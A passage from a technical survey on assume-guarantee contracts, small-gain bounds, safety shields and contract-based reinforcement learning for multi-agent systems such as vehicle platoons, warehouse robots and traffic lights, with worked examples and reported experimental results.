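In the contracts described so far, a controller either keeps a guarantee or breaks it. *Contract-based Design and Verification of Multi-Agent Systems with Quantitative Temporal Requirements* (Dewes and Dimitrova, 2024) instead scores each trace between 0 and 1. In its example, two lorries and a camera vehicle serve a building site. The camera vehicle and at least one lorry must reach the site within two steps of every call. This shared task makes up half of the total score, and each vehicle's own task makes up a sixth. A lorry scores 0 for its own task if it stops taking its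 regular two-step breaks at the base. Otherwise, it scores 1 if it never travels in bad weather and ½ if it ever does.

In good weather the vehicles can reach a total score of 1. If calls come in bad weather, one lorry can make all those trips, for a total of 11/12. If the calls come too often for one lorry to take its breaks as well, the best possible total is 5/6. The vehicles can reach it if both lorries travel in bad weather, or if one makes every such trip and gives up its breaks. Separately designed lorries might each wait for the other to go, so the contract also specifies which divisions of the score it allows.

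The vehicles must achieve the best total that the calls and the weather allow. The guarantee therefore falls from 1 to 11/12 to 5/6 as conditions get worse, instead of failing completely. This standard is hard to meet because the best total depends on the whole sequence of calls, and the vehicles must act before they know the rest of it.

The gradual weakening covers only bad conditions outside the group, because Dewes and Dimitrova assume that the agents within it cooperate. If one lorry drifts and stops answering calls, the contract gives the other lorry no reduced score to fall back on.

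### Bounds that neighbours pass to each other

In a parametric contract, an agent guarantees less as its neighbour behaves worse. *A Small Gain Theorem for Parametric Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (Kim, Arcak and Seshia, 2017) replaces a single assumption with a range of assumptions, each paired with its own guarantee.

Suppose two neighbouring crossings send traffic to each other, and that each one's delay is at most half the other's plus 0.1 minutes. If x and y are the two delays, then

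x ≤ 0.5y + 0.1 and y ≤ 0.5x + 0.1.

Each bound depends on the other, so the reasoning is circular, but it becomes sound once there is some finite bound to start from. If neither delay ever exceeds 1 minute, the contracts imply that neither exceeds 0.6. Applying them repeatedly lowers the bound to 0.4, then 0.3, then 0.25, approaching 0.2. Neither crossing is therefore delayed by more than 0.2 minutes.

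With a factor of 1.2 instead of 0.5, the same steps give bounds of 1.3, then 1.66, then 2.09 minutes. The crossings may still run on time, but the contracts no longer prove a bound tighter than the initial 1 minute, and they prove no bound at all if no initial one is known.

More generally, let x ≤ g₁y + c₁ and y ≤ g₂x + c₂. The bounds settle if g₁g₂ < 1, which engineers call the small-gain condition, and then

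x ≤ (c₁ + g₁c₂) / (1 − g₁g₂).

One agent may therefore amplify the second agent's deviations if the second damps the first's enough. With factors of 1.5 and 0.5 and constants of 0.1, the bounds are 1.0 and 0.6.

This contract degrades far better than a fixed one. If the neighbour's delay drifts from 0.2 to 0.3 minutes, the bound on the first crossing rises from 0.2 to 0.25, whereas a contract that assumed a delay of at most 0.2 would be void. Drift in how strongly the neighbour reacts is more dangerous. If retraining raises the neighbour's reaction factor from 0.5 to 1.9, the bounds rise to 3.0 and 5.8 minutes, and at a factor of 2 there is no bound.

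The theorem also covers requirements in temporal logic. Kim, Arcak and Seshia use it to certify that two connected stretches of motorway have only intermittent congestion. *Controller synthesis for interconnected systems using parametric assume-guarantee contracts* (Al Khatib and Zamani, 2020) extends the method from checking systems to designing controllers. It divides the range of possible neighbour behaviour into regions and computes a controller for each. The running system switches to the controller for the region its neighbours are currently in. If the design fails, the algorithm tries smaller regions, up to a limit.

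### Calculating the combined contract

Designers who connect several components need to know what the whole system assumes and guarantees. Narter and colleagues published the first method for calculating this for GR(1) contracts in October 2026. The hard part is removing internal signals. A contract for the whole crossing should describe vehicles and waiting times, but not the messages its components send each other.

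The exact result of removing a signal may not fit the GR(1) form. Suppose a driver is ready to leave again and again, but gets out only if the barrier is up at one of those moments. To guarantee that every such driver gets out, the barrier must eventually go up and stay up, because a barrier that only goes up again and again may be down whenever the driver is ready. GR(1) cannot express this condition, so the new method would return a stricter one that fits, namely that the barrier is always up.

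The results are therefore safe, but a combined contract may assume more than it needs to or guarantee less than it could. In 16,000 checks on random problems, Narter and colleagues found no wrong result. When the answer was non-trivial, the method found it exactly in 35.3% of cases for sufficient conditions, which are used for assumptions, and in 78.6% of cases for consequences, which are used for guarantees.

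In speed tests against an exact method based on the tool Spot, the new method took at most 0.36 seconds with up to eight recurring guarantees. Spot took 62 seconds with five and more than 300 with six. But the new method was slower when it had to remove many signals, taking 137 seconds for seven signals, compared with 7.8 for Spot.

For the emergency-braking system from the first section, the calculation took less than a second and revealed a condition that is in neither component's contract. The supervisor receives a warning signal when an obstacle is between 10 and 15 metres away. Between 15 and 20 metres, it receives no warning and may command a speed below 2 m/s, which the vehicle does not accept while in its moving mode. The combined contract therefore assumes that the obstacle is never measured between 15 and 20 metres away.

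Narter and colleagues present this as a compatibility requirement, but their figures show that ordinary driving would break it. The system measures distance once a second. A car 20 metres from a stationary obstacle may travel at most 4.5 metres before the next measurement, leaving it 15.5 metres away. Starting further back doesn't help, so the car can't reach the warning zone without a measurement in the excluded range. The speeds are illustrative, and the problem would disappear if the vehicle accepted commands down to 1.5 m/s.

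## Shields for learning agents that rely on each other's promises

The controllers in the previous section choose every action. A shield comes from the same kind of calculation, but it only removes unsafe actions and lets a learning agent choose among the rest. The agent can then learn by trial and error without causing accidents.

An ordinary reinforcement learning agent learns what an action does by trying it, so it has to try dangerous actions too. Designers can deduct reward for accidents, but that only makes accidents rarer. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) brought shields to learning agents, and in its tests the shielded agents did at least as well as unshielded ones.

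### How to compute a shield

In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) treat the calculation as a game between the agent and its environment, which includes all the other agents. The designer supplies a finite-state model and marks some states as unsafe.

1. Start with the set of unsafe states, such as those in which two robots have collided.
2. Add every state from which the environment can force the agent into the set, whatever the agent does. Könighofer and colleagues call these states dangerous.
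3. Repeat until there is nothing left to add.
4. The remaining states form the winning region. In each of them, permit exactly those actions that keep the agent inside the region however the environment responds.

Suppose a cart is approaching the end of a track. At each step it can change its speed by at most 1 metre per step, and it then moves at the new speed. If its speed is 3 and 2 metres of track are left, braking to 2 uses up both metres, and the next move, at a speed of at least 1, takes it off the end. The second round of the calculation therefore marks this state as dangerous, even though the cart is still on the track. With 3 metres left at the same speed, the cart can move 2 metres, then 1, and then stop, so the shield permits only braking.

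Some shields give the agent a list of permitted actions, called a mask. Others check the action the agent chooses and replace it with a safe one if it is unsafe. Replacement is easier to add to an existing learning program, but the program must credit the reward to the action carried out. Otherwise, the agent will learn to associate the safe action's reward with the unsafe action it chose.

The guarantee holds only in the model. If the model leaves out the wind, a shielded drone can still hit a building.

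### One shield for a whole team

*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) extended shields to several agents that learn together. A central shield receives each agent's proposed action. If the combination is unsafe, the shield changes as few actions as it can.

The computation needed to build a central shield grows exponentially with the number of agents. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024) encountered this problem with a simulated line of cars in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*. Every second, each car changes its speed by −2, 0 or 2 m/s. Speeds range from −10 to 20 m/s, and the gap between neighbours must stay between 0 and 200 metres. With gaps measured in whole metres, two cars have about 51,000 combinations of speed and gap, three have 164 million, and ten have about 6 × 10³².

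For three cars, the calculation of a central shield was stopped after 12 hours, when it was less than 3% complete. It finished only after the maximum gap was lowered to 50 metres, and even then it took 78 minutes.

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues reduced the computation by using several shields, each responsible for part of the state space. Agents join and leave shields as they move between these parts. Each shield must still receive the proposed actions of all its agents before any of them can act, so robots without a fast and reliable connection need local shields, which each robot can run by itself.

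### A game with one unsafe outcome

*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) uses a small game to explain what local shields lose. Two agents each choose 0 or 1 at the same time. The only unsafe outcome is both choosing 1, and the team earns most when agent 1 chooses 1 and agent 2 chooses 0.

A worst-case local shield guards against anything the other agent might do, so it has to forbid 1 in case the other agent also chooses 1. If both agents use worst-case shields, they can only play (0,0). But if agent 2 promises always to play 0, agent 1 can safely play 1.

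| Shields | Agent 1 may play | Agent 2 may play | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One central shield | 0 or 1, but not both agents 1 | 0 or 1, but not both agents 1 | (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) |
| Worst-case local shields | 0 | 0 | (0,0) |
| Agent 2 promises to play 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 | (0,0), (1,0) |
| Agent 1 promises to play 0 | 0 | 0 or 1 | (0,0), (0,1) |

No pair of local shields can permit all three safe outcomes. If each agent may sometimes play 1 and neither knows what the other is about to do, they will eventually both play 1. Designers therefore have to decide which safe outcomes to give up.

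### Splitting a central shield

Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2022), in *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, start from a finished central shield and split it into local ones. For each state, their algorithm does the following:

1. It picks any one safe joint action and permits each agent its part of it.
2. It considers the agents' other actions one at a time. It permits an action if every combination with what the other agents may already do is safe.
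3. It also rejects an action if permitting it would leave an agent unable to tell, from its own observations, which state the shield is in next.

Suppose the algorithm starts with (0,0) in the game and considers agent 1 first. It permits agent 1 to play 1, because (1,0) is safe. It then does not permit agent 2 to play 1, because that would make (1,1) possible. Agent 1 gets what Melcer and colleagues call the "right of way".

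Splitting therefore does better than worst-case shields because of an unwritten promise. Agent 1 can safely play 1 only because agent 2's shield forbids 1. But which agent gets the right of way is arbitrary. If the algorithm had processed agent 2 first, agent 2 would have had it and the team would have lost its best outcome.

Melcer and colleagues tested the method with pairs of robots that had to swap places on four grid maps. Each robot had five actions, so a pair had 25 joint actions. The central shield permitted 23.3 of these on average, and the split shields permitted 22.1. Neither kind of shield allowed any collisions, while robots trained without shields had up to 12.3 collisions per 100 test runs. Average reward with split shields was usually close to that with a central shield, and at worst about 8 points lower out of 88.

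In a harder test, the agents had momentum and could see each other's position but not speed. Starting from random positions, unshielded agents broke the safety rule 116 times per 100 runs and earned an average reward of 33. Agents with split shields never broke it and earned 81. A shield can calculate the current speed from successive positions, which these simple learners could not do.

The method has to build a central shield before splitting it among the agents, so it doesn't save that computation. With only two agents, the central shields had 71,130 and 170,348 states before simplification. Melcer and colleagues also wrote several versions of their environment models, each with "subtle but serious bugs", before they had accurate ones. If a shield is based on a faulty model, splitting it passes the fault on to every agent.

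The 2022 method also requires all agents to observe the same safety-relevant information. The same three researchers removed that restriction in *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* (2024). In *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, they present a way to learn shields without a model or a written safety requirement.

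In *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Yang and Yoshida (2026) measured how much limited sight weakens shields. Their shields track every state that fits what the agent has seen so far and permit only actions that are safe in all of them. The table shows results for three agents that move at random on a crowded grid of 16 cells. A shield fails when it finds no action guaranteed to be safe.

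| Shield | Sight | Runs with a collision | Runs with a shield failure | Runs where all reached their targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 96.9% | – | 3.1% |
| Cautious | 1 cell | 0% | 0% | 0.6% |
| Permissive | 1 cell | 0% | 41.4% | 25.6% |
| Permissive | 2 cells | 0% | 2.2% | 53.3% |

The cautious shield kept the agents safe mainly by keeping them still. The permissive shield let them move, but when it could see only a short distance, it often let them reach positions where it could no longer guarantee anything. Extending that range by one cell removed most of these failures.

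### Promises in a fixed order

Brorholt and colleagues avoid the central shield by specifying the promises in advance. In their line of cars, the front car drives unpredictably and each of the others has its own shield. Each shield receives only its car's speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them.

The initial safety requirement was only that each car keep a safe distance from the car ahead. A shield can enforce this only for the rearmost car. Any other car might be hit from behind. In this model, the collision brings the car to a standstill, so it can't move away if the car ahead reverses.

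The solution is to let each car assume that the car behind will not hit it. The cars are numbered from the back, so car 1 is the rearmost:

1. Car 1 has nobody behind it. Its shield keeps a safe distance from car 2 whatever the other cars do.
2. Car 2's shield assumes that car 1 keeps its distance, which step 1 has already established.
3. Car 3's shield assumes the same of cars 1 and 2, and so on up the line.

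Each promise relies only on earlier ones, so the argument is not circular. The shields need no communication once the cars are moving, because the promises are built into them.

All the controlled cars face the same task, so one shield can be copied to each of them. The shield for a line of ten cars took 6.5 seconds to compute. In the reduced problem, computing the local shields took 3 seconds, compared with 78 minutes for a central shield.

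Sometimes the agents have to promise more than the overall safety requirement includes. In a second test, ten chemical production units pass liquid to one another. No unit's tank may overflow, and the tanks of the two units that supply the customers may not run empty. Those two units can't guarantee this alone, because their outside supplier can't always meet the demand. Brorholt and colleagues therefore had every unit promise not to run empty. They chose these promises by hand and describe finding them as "an art".

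The fixed order also helps with learning. Once the shields prevent cars from hitting those ahead, what a car experiences depends only on the cars in front of it. The controlled car nearest the front can therefore learn first, and its policy is then fixed while the next one learns. This removes the main difficulty for co-learning agents, which is that each has to learn while the others around it are changing. However, each car minimises only its own cost, which may not be best for the whole line.

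The cost in the experiment was the sum of all the gaps over 100 seconds, so closer driving was better.

| Method for ten cars | Lowest cost | Average gap | Safe by construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice among permitted actions | 71,871 | 80 m | Yes |
| Shielded cars trained one after another | 26,435 | 29 m | Yes |
| MAPPO, a standard method for training teams, without shields | 16,854 | 19 m or less | No |

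A single shielded policy that controlled all the cars did hardly better than random choice, because it had too many combinations to explore. MAPPO's best policy had the lowest cost, even though every unsafe step carried a penalty of 1,600. It kept the cars very close together, which lowered the cost but led to some crashes.

### Promises that support each other

In some tasks, the promises can't be ordered so that each relies only on earlier ones. When two robots carry a sheet of glass, for example, each can keep its end level only while the other does the same, so neither promise can come first. Adalat and colleagues handle such cases by checking all the promises at once. The promises are all safety properties, for which circular reasoning can be sound.

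They begin with a safety requirement for the whole team and give each agent a local obligation, such as "always keep your end level". Together, these obligations must imply the team's requirement. A program then checks whether local shields can enforce them:

1. It turns each obligation into a small monitor that reads the events the agent can observe. The monitor enters a bad state as soon as the obligation is broken beyond repair.
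2. It combines the environment with all the monitors. A state of this product records both the situation in the environment and the state of every monitor.
3. It starts with the set of all product states and deletes those in which a monitor is in a bad state.
4. It looks for a set of permitted actions for each agent, with at least one action in each set, such that every combination leads only to states that are still in the set. If a state has no such choice, the program deletes it.
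5. It repeats step 4, because each deletion can make other states untenable. When nothing more can be deleted, what remains is the greatest fixed point, the largest set of states in which the agents can stay.

If the starting state is still in the set, the contract is certified. For each remaining state, the program picks the choice that permits the most actions in total, and each agent's part of that choice becomes that agent's mask.

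For the two robots, the program keeps the states in which both ends are level, because in those states it can restrict each robot to holding on. Neither robot has to go first. In the game, if agent 2's obligation is always to play 0, the program gives agent 1 the mask {0, 1} and agent 2 the mask {0}.

Each agent must also be able to work out its own mask from its observations and the contract in force. It doesn't need to know the other agents' masks.

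Adalat and colleagues prove three theorems about certified contracts:

- *Soundness.* If every agent always acts within its mask, all the obligations hold and so does the team's safety requirement. The proof is by induction. The team starts inside the certified set, and every permitted combination of actions keeps it there.
- *Recovery of the best safe policy.* Suppose the designers have a library of certified contracts, and at least one of them permits the best safe policy. Then the best result available under the library equals the best safe result overall. The theorem doesn't say that the agents will find it.
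- *Safe selection.* The team may use a different certified contract in each episode, meaning each complete run of the task. Every episode must begin in a state that its contract covers and keep the same contract to the end.

### Choosing a contract during training

Safety alone doesn't determine which contract to use. In the game, either agent can safely promise to play 0, but only agent 2's promise permits the best outcome. Adalat and colleagues therefore let the team try different certified contracts during training and compare the rewards.

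They treat this as a bandit problem, named after slot machines, in which a player must decide whether to keep using the machine that has paid best or try another. The team trains under one contract for a block of five or ten episodes. Once every contract has had a turn, the selector picks the one with the highest value of

m + β √(ln(1 + N) / n),

where m is the average reward under that contract, n is the number of blocks it has had and N is the total for all contracts. The second term favours contracts with few trials, and β sets how strongly. After each block, all earlier results lose 5% of their weight, because the agents are still learning and old rewards soon become misleading.

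Suppose β is 1, the contract in which agent 2 promises has averaged a reward of 5.0 over 8 blocks, and the alternative has averaged 4.6 over 2 blocks. The alternative has the higher value, 5.70 compared with 5.55, so the team tries it again. If it keeps earning less reward, its value falls and the team returns to the first contract.

The selector doesn't need to check contracts for safety, because every contract in the library already has a safety proof. Adalat and colleagues don't prove that the selector settles on the best contract.

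### Results in six environments

They compared 15 learning methods in six simulated environments. Eight of the methods had no shields, five had ordinary shields and two had contracts. Each method had three training runs of a million steps. The table shows what the safety requirement rules out and how many contracts the program tried and certified.

| Environment | Must never happen | Contracts tried | Certified |
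|---|---|---|---|
| Car platoon | A gap becomes too small or too large | 12,001 | 22 |
| Flatland (trains) | A train gets stuck in a deadlock | 4,097 | 337 |
| Level-Based Foraging | An attempt to collect food fails | 4,097 | 390 |
| Connector (routes on a grid) | Somebody blocks an agent's reserved route | 4,097 | 81 |
| RWARE (warehouse) | An empty robot keeps blocking one with a requested shelf | 1,369 | 16 |
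| Pressure Plate | A runner loses its way back through a door | 2 | 1 |

Ordinary local shields were possible in the first three environments. There, agents with contracts earned more reward than agents with those shields, and nearly as much as a shielded team under central control.

In the other three, no worst-case local shields exist for the safety requirement. An agent in Connector can't force a teammate off its reserved route, so it can't guarantee on its own that the route stays clear. In the warehouse, whether one robot blocks another depends on what both do at the same step. In Pressure Plate, two agents hold doors open by standing on plates while a third, the runner, goes through. The runner can't guarantee its way back if the others may walk off. With contracts, the plate holders promise to stay until the runner reaches the goal, so the runner can go through.

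For Pressure Plate, Adalat and colleagues gave the ordinary methods a stricter shield that never lets the runner enter the doorways. The runner then can't complete its task, so outperforming these methods is not much of an achievement.

A comparison with split central shields would have been more informative. Central shields worked in all six environments, and Melcer and colleagues proved that their method turns any central shield into local ones that always permit at least one joint action, if the agents share the necessary information. The three environments therefore rule out worst-case shields, but probably not every local shield without a written contract. In the warehouse, none of the retained contracts was stricter than the original safety requirement. The benefit there came from computing the masks together, which splitting also does.

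Contracts make it possible to choose who gets the right of way according to reward, but they lose much of the speed of ordered promises. Each of Brorholt and colleagues' shields needs only three quantities, while the product in the circular method contains the whole environment and all the monitors. None of the six environments had more than three learning agents, and the platoon had three cars with a top speed of 2 m/s.

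### Learning inside the mask and leaving it

The soundness theorem covers every action that the masks permit, so it holds however the agents choose among them. The agents can all keep learning indefinitely and at the same time, and they can even switch learning methods. These changes never break what the other agents assume, so they don't count as drift.

The team can also change contracts between episodes, but all the agents must switch at the same time. Suppose the team in the game switches from agent 2's promise to agent 1's, but agent 1 gets the message one step late. During that step, agent 1 still has the mask {0, 1} from the old contract and agent 2 already has {0, 1} from the new one, so both may play 1. Agents therefore need to communicate between episodes during training, though not while they act.

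An agent that acts outside its mask voids the theorem. This could happen because of a software fault, an attack, or an update that removes the shield. Suppose agent 2 has promised to play 0 but plays 1 with probability 0.001 at each step, independently of what happened before. If agent 1 always plays 1, the chance of an unsafe outcome within 1,000 steps is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

The table gives the same chance for rarer breaches, and for an agent 1 that plays 1 only half the time.

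| Chance of a breach per step | Agent 1 always plays 1 | Agent 1 plays 1 half the time | Agent 1 has a worst-case shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 63% | 39% | 0% |
| 0.0001 | 9.5% | 4.9% | 0% |
| 0.00001 | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0% |

With a worst-case shield, agent 1 always plays 0, so nothing that agent 2 does can produce (1,1).

Agent 2 is responsible for the unsafe outcome if responsibility means breaking a rule that others relied on. The answer differs under a replay, because agent 1 could also have prevented the outcome by playing 0. But agent 1 had no reason to play 0, since its shield had certified action 1 as safe.

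How far the damage from a broken promise spreads depends on how the promises rely on one another. If car 5 in the line of cars takes an action outside its mask, cars 1 to 4 keep their guarantees because they never relied on car 5. Car 4 will therefore not run into it, and only the cars ahead of car 5 lose their protection. In the sheet-of-glass example, each robot's promise relies on the other's, so one breach leaves neither robot with a guarantee.

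The circular method also gives no guidance once a breach takes the team outside the certified set, because the masks are defined only inside it. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) describes the same gap in shields for a single agent. In its example, a mine pump must run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane, on the assumption that the two never occur together. When they do, no action satisfies both rules.

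Their program checks for broken assumptions. When it finds one, it pauses the agent, weakens the contract much as in the previous section, and computes a new shield.

Such a repair protects only against later breaches. If agent 1 always plays 1, agent 2's first breach causes an accident. If agent 1 plays 1 half the time, the first breach is harmless in half of cases, and agent 1 can then switch to a worst-case shield. With a breach probability of 0.001 per step, switching lowers the risk of an accident over 1,000 steps from 39% to 32%.

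### When relying on others is worth it

Agent 1 faces the same choice as a driver in the yielding game, except that it has agent 2's promise instead of a guess about whether the other driver will yield. If the harm from an accident is 10,000 times the gain from one step, relying on the promise is better on average only if agent 2 breaks it less than about once in 10,000 steps.

A designer who installs and maintains every shield in a warehouse may be able to show that breaches are that rare. Showing this is much harder when the robots belong to different companies, or when some of the agents are people. In *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams*, Klukas and Neary (2026) train agents to meet contracts with a required probability instead of strictly enforcing them.

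Designers can also let an agent rely partly on another agent's promise. Könighofer and colleagues describe shields that permit an action if the risk over a set number of steps stays below a limit. In the game, such a shield could account for the chance that agent 2 breaks its promise. With a breach probability of 0.001 per step and a risk limit of 1% over 1,000 steps, agent 1 could play action 1 in at most 10 of those steps, so it would keep 1% of the gain that the promise was meant to provide.

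## Training agents to meet contracts with a required probability of success

A shield enforces a contract by removing the actions that would break it. A designer can instead leave every action available and reward the agent for meeting its contract. The agent then learns to meet the contract most of the time, with a probability of, say, 97%. This approach suits tasks in which no choice of actions works every time, for example because a robot's wheels sometimes slip.

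### From a contract to a reward

In *Assume-Guarantee Reinforcement Learning*, Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2024) write contracts as regular languages, which are sets of sequences that a finite automaton can recognise. A finite automaton has a fixed number of states, reads one event at a time and changes state accordingly.

In one example, a heated room must stay between 17 and 23 degrees for 40 steps and be between 21 and 22 degrees at least once. The automaton has to track only how many steps have passed and whether the temperature has reached the narrower range. If the temperature leaves the wider range, the contract fails. If 40 steps pass and both conditions hold, the automaton enters its accepting state.

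The agent earns a reward of 1 when the automaton reaches that state and 0 otherwise. Its average reward is its probability of success, so maximising reward maximises the chance of meeting the contract. This probability measures how often an agent succeeds, whereas Dewes and Dimitrova's graded guarantees measure how well it does.

### Training against the worst neighbour the contract allows

A room's temperature also depends on the rooms next to it. When agents learn together, each one's environment keeps changing. Kazemi and colleagues avoid this by training each agent separately, against an opponent that stands in for its neighbours.

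In another of their examples, each traffic light must keep its queue to at most 20 cars. It knows only whether a neighbouring queue has fewer than 10 cars, 10 to 20, or more than 20. Each step of training has three moves:

1. The opponent picks the neighbour's next category from those that the neighbour's contract still allows.
2. The agent sees the category and chooses an action.
3. The opponent picks the exact state within that category that is worst for the agent.

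The agent learns by minimax-Q learning, which keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the value of each action a in each state s. After each move it updates the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α (r + γ · best Q(s′, a′))

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, α sets the speed of learning and γ discounts later rewards. "Best" means the highest value if the agent moves next and the lowest if the opponent does. Suppose an action has an estimated value of 0.6, and the opponent can then choose between moves worth 0.9 and 0.4. With α = 0.5, γ = 1 and no immediate reward, the new estimate is 0.5. If the agent had instead expected the other player to help by choosing the move worth 0.9, the new estimate would be 0.75.

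As with shields, the real neighbours can keep learning as long as they stay within their contracts.

### Why the probabilities multiply

As in earlier proofs, Kazemi and colleagues avoid circular reasoning by induction, here on the number of steps left. If v₁ and v₂ are two agents' probabilities of success against their worst opponents, then

P(both succeed) ≥ v₁ × v₂.

They also state a version for tasks without a deadline, in which each probability covers only neighbours that eventually complete their own task. A variant of the two robots at the doorway is a counterexample. Suppose each robot enters at the start with probability 0.001 and otherwise copies the other. If one robot eventually enters, the other is certain to enter too, so this version gives a bound of 1 × 1 = 1. But with probability 0.998 neither robot enters at the start, and both wait forever. A deadline removes the problem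 because the worst-case neighbour then enters at the last permitted step, too late for the other robot to copy it.

### Robots, rooms and traffic lights

Kazemi and colleagues tested the method on three tasks, using an ordinary laptop. In the first, two robots on a grid of 12 cells learned to swap places without colliding, which took 10 minutes. The second task was heating a ring of 16 rooms. The rooms are alike, so one policy worked for all of them, and training it also took 10 minutes. In the third, each traffic light in a network of nine junctions had to keep its queue within a limit for 100 steps. Training took 100 minutes.

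*Assume-Guarantee Reinforcement Learning* measures success in the rooms and at the junctions by running the trained policies 1,000 times at each stage of training. These runs show how the agents perform with the neighbours they had, not with the worst neighbours allowed. According to the paper's appendix, minimax-Q learning finds the correct values if, among other things, the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. That theorem does not cover the neural-network version that learned to control the rooms and traffic lights.

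The bound also weakens as the number of agents grows. If each of 16 rooms in a ring succeeds with probability 0.99 against worst-case neighbours, the lower bound for the whole ring is the product of those probabilities, which is only about 0.85.

### Between worst-case and cooperative neighbours

Planning for the worst neighbour can make an agent too cautious. At the other extreme, *Reward Machines for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) trains each agent with idealised teammates, who always do their part after a random delay.

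In *Compositional Planning for Logically Constrained Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes*, Kalagarla, Low and colleagues study two agents that share a reward. Each agent also has its own logical requirement, such as reaching a goal while avoiding an obstacle. Each assumes that the other will meet its requirement with at least a set probability, such as 0.9, but will otherwise do whatever lowers the shared reward most. Similarly, drivers at a junction expect each other to obey traffic law but not to save anyone else time.

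In the first experiment, two unreliable robots had to reach their goals on a grid and received a higher reward when they were in different cells. The table compares a single plan for both robots with a separate plan for each.

| Grid | Time for a single plan | Time for separate plans | Reward with separate plans, relative to a single plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 111 s | 2.2 s | 97.9% |
| 6 × 6 | 52 min | 11 s | 98.2% |
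| 8 × 8 | 9.5 h | 57 s | 98.6% |

The separate plans lose little reward, but the method needs an exact model of how the robots move. It also requires that neither robot's movements affect the other's, so it doesn't cover robots that can collide. Each robot's assumption about the other therefore matters only for the shared reward. If one robot stops meeting its requirement, the other still reaches its own goal as often as before.

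### Calculating joint success

Kalagarla and colleagues combine the two requirements with the union bound, which adds up the probabilities of failure. If each agent fails at most 10% of the time, at least one of them fails at most 20% of the time. *Reward Machines for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* gives the general rule for N agents with success probabilities p₁ to p_N:

p₁ + … + p_N − (N − 1) ≤ P(all succeed) ≤ the smallest of p₁, …, p_N

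Suppose a task needs three agents to each meet a contract, and each agent succeeds with probability 0.97. In 100 typical runs, each agent fails three times. The team succeeds in 91 runs if the failures all occur in different runs, and in 97 if they all occur in the same three. Now suppose one agent's success probability drops to 0.80.

| | Lower bound | If failures are independent | Upper bound |
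|---|---|---|---|
| All three at 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.913 | 0.97 |
| One drifts to 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.753 | 0.80 |

The lower bound drops by as much as the drifting agent's success rate, and the other two agents cannot make up for it however well they perform. The union bound holds whether or not the agents tend to fail together, but multiplying ordinary success rates requires the agents to fail independently. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) lists this independence as an extra condition for combining the probabilities of two agents. Kazemi and colleagues can multiply because their probabilities are already calculated for the worst-case neighbour.

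With many agents, the union bound soon becomes useless. At 0.97 each, it guarantees nothing for 34 contracts.

### Assigning, training and re-testing

If an agent can't reach its required probability, the designer needs another plan. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality* (Neary, Samyal and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that replans automatically for a single agent crossing a labyrinth, with a separate policy for each room. The agent had to complete the route with probability 0.95. The program first chose the shortest route, which required a success rate of 0.97 in a room containing lava. Training stalled at 0.88 there, so the program switched to a longer route without lava and trained the policies for those rooms instead.

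Klukas and Neary extended the method to teams whose members have different abilities. Their contracts have five parts:

- a subtask, meaning the events that somebody must bring about;
- an automaton that tracks whether each event may be needed later, is needed now or can no longer be needed;
- a time limit for each event;
- a required probability of success for each event;
- a dispatch rule that determines which event comes next.

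The contract doesn't specify who carries out the subtask, so any agent that is good enough can take it over.

Their main example is Chess-Maze, in which a king, a rook and a knight each move roughly as in chess. They press coloured plates to open gates so that the king can reach a throne. Some gates open only while two pieces hold down different plates, and moves go wrong with probability 0.2, sometimes landing a piece in lava. The program repeats a cycle:

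1. An optimiser assigns an agent to each event and sets the required probabilities. It looks for the plan that demands the least improvement on what the agents can already do.
2. Up to ten policies that fall short of their requirements train further.
3. The program tests each of these policies in 128 episodes and gives the success rates to the optimiser.

The cycle ends when every policy meets its requirement, no plan can work or the training budget runs out.

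At first the optimiser chose the upper of two routes and assigned the king a yellow plate that only the knight can reach at that stage. After 940,000 training steps, the king succeeded at this task in 1% of tests and at reaching the throne in 55%. The optimiser then switched to the lower route and reassigned several plates, including two to the knight. After 2.75 million steps, the six events in the final plan had success rates between 0.98 and 1. Taken at face value, these rates give a lower bound of 0.96 on the probability that all six succeed. The team then completed the maze in the one run that Klukas and Neary report.

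They also compared the method with three others on two button-pressing tasks and a shared kitchen task. With five training runs per task, each using a different seed, every team succeeded in all 50 of its final tests. However, a team that fails 5% of the time would still pass all 50 about 8% of the time.

The other methods took roughly 7 to 11 times as long to train as the new method. On one of the button tasks, their median times were 10 to 11 seconds, compared with 1.1 seconds for the new method. These figures come from short trials with three seeds and don't measure the time needed to reach a given success rate. The new method stored its policies in tables while the others trained neural networks, which may account for part of the difference.

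### Agents that are supposed to be idle

Klukas and Neary's method dispatches one event at a time. While one agent works, the others follow an idle policy, and the theory assumes that idle agents affect neither the working agent nor its surroundings. This assumption holds in Chess-Maze because pieces can share a cell, but it fails in a warehouse if an idle robot blocks an aisle.

The premise removes most of the interaction that makes multi-agent safety difficult, and it creates a promise that no success rate measures. Suppose the rook presses a plate, which completes its event, and must then stay there while the knight goes through the gate. If the rook drifts off the plate, the gate closes and the knight fails, but the rook's own success rate is still perfect. Re-testing the knight wouldn't reveal the cause if the test uses a rook that stays put.

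### When re-testing catches drift

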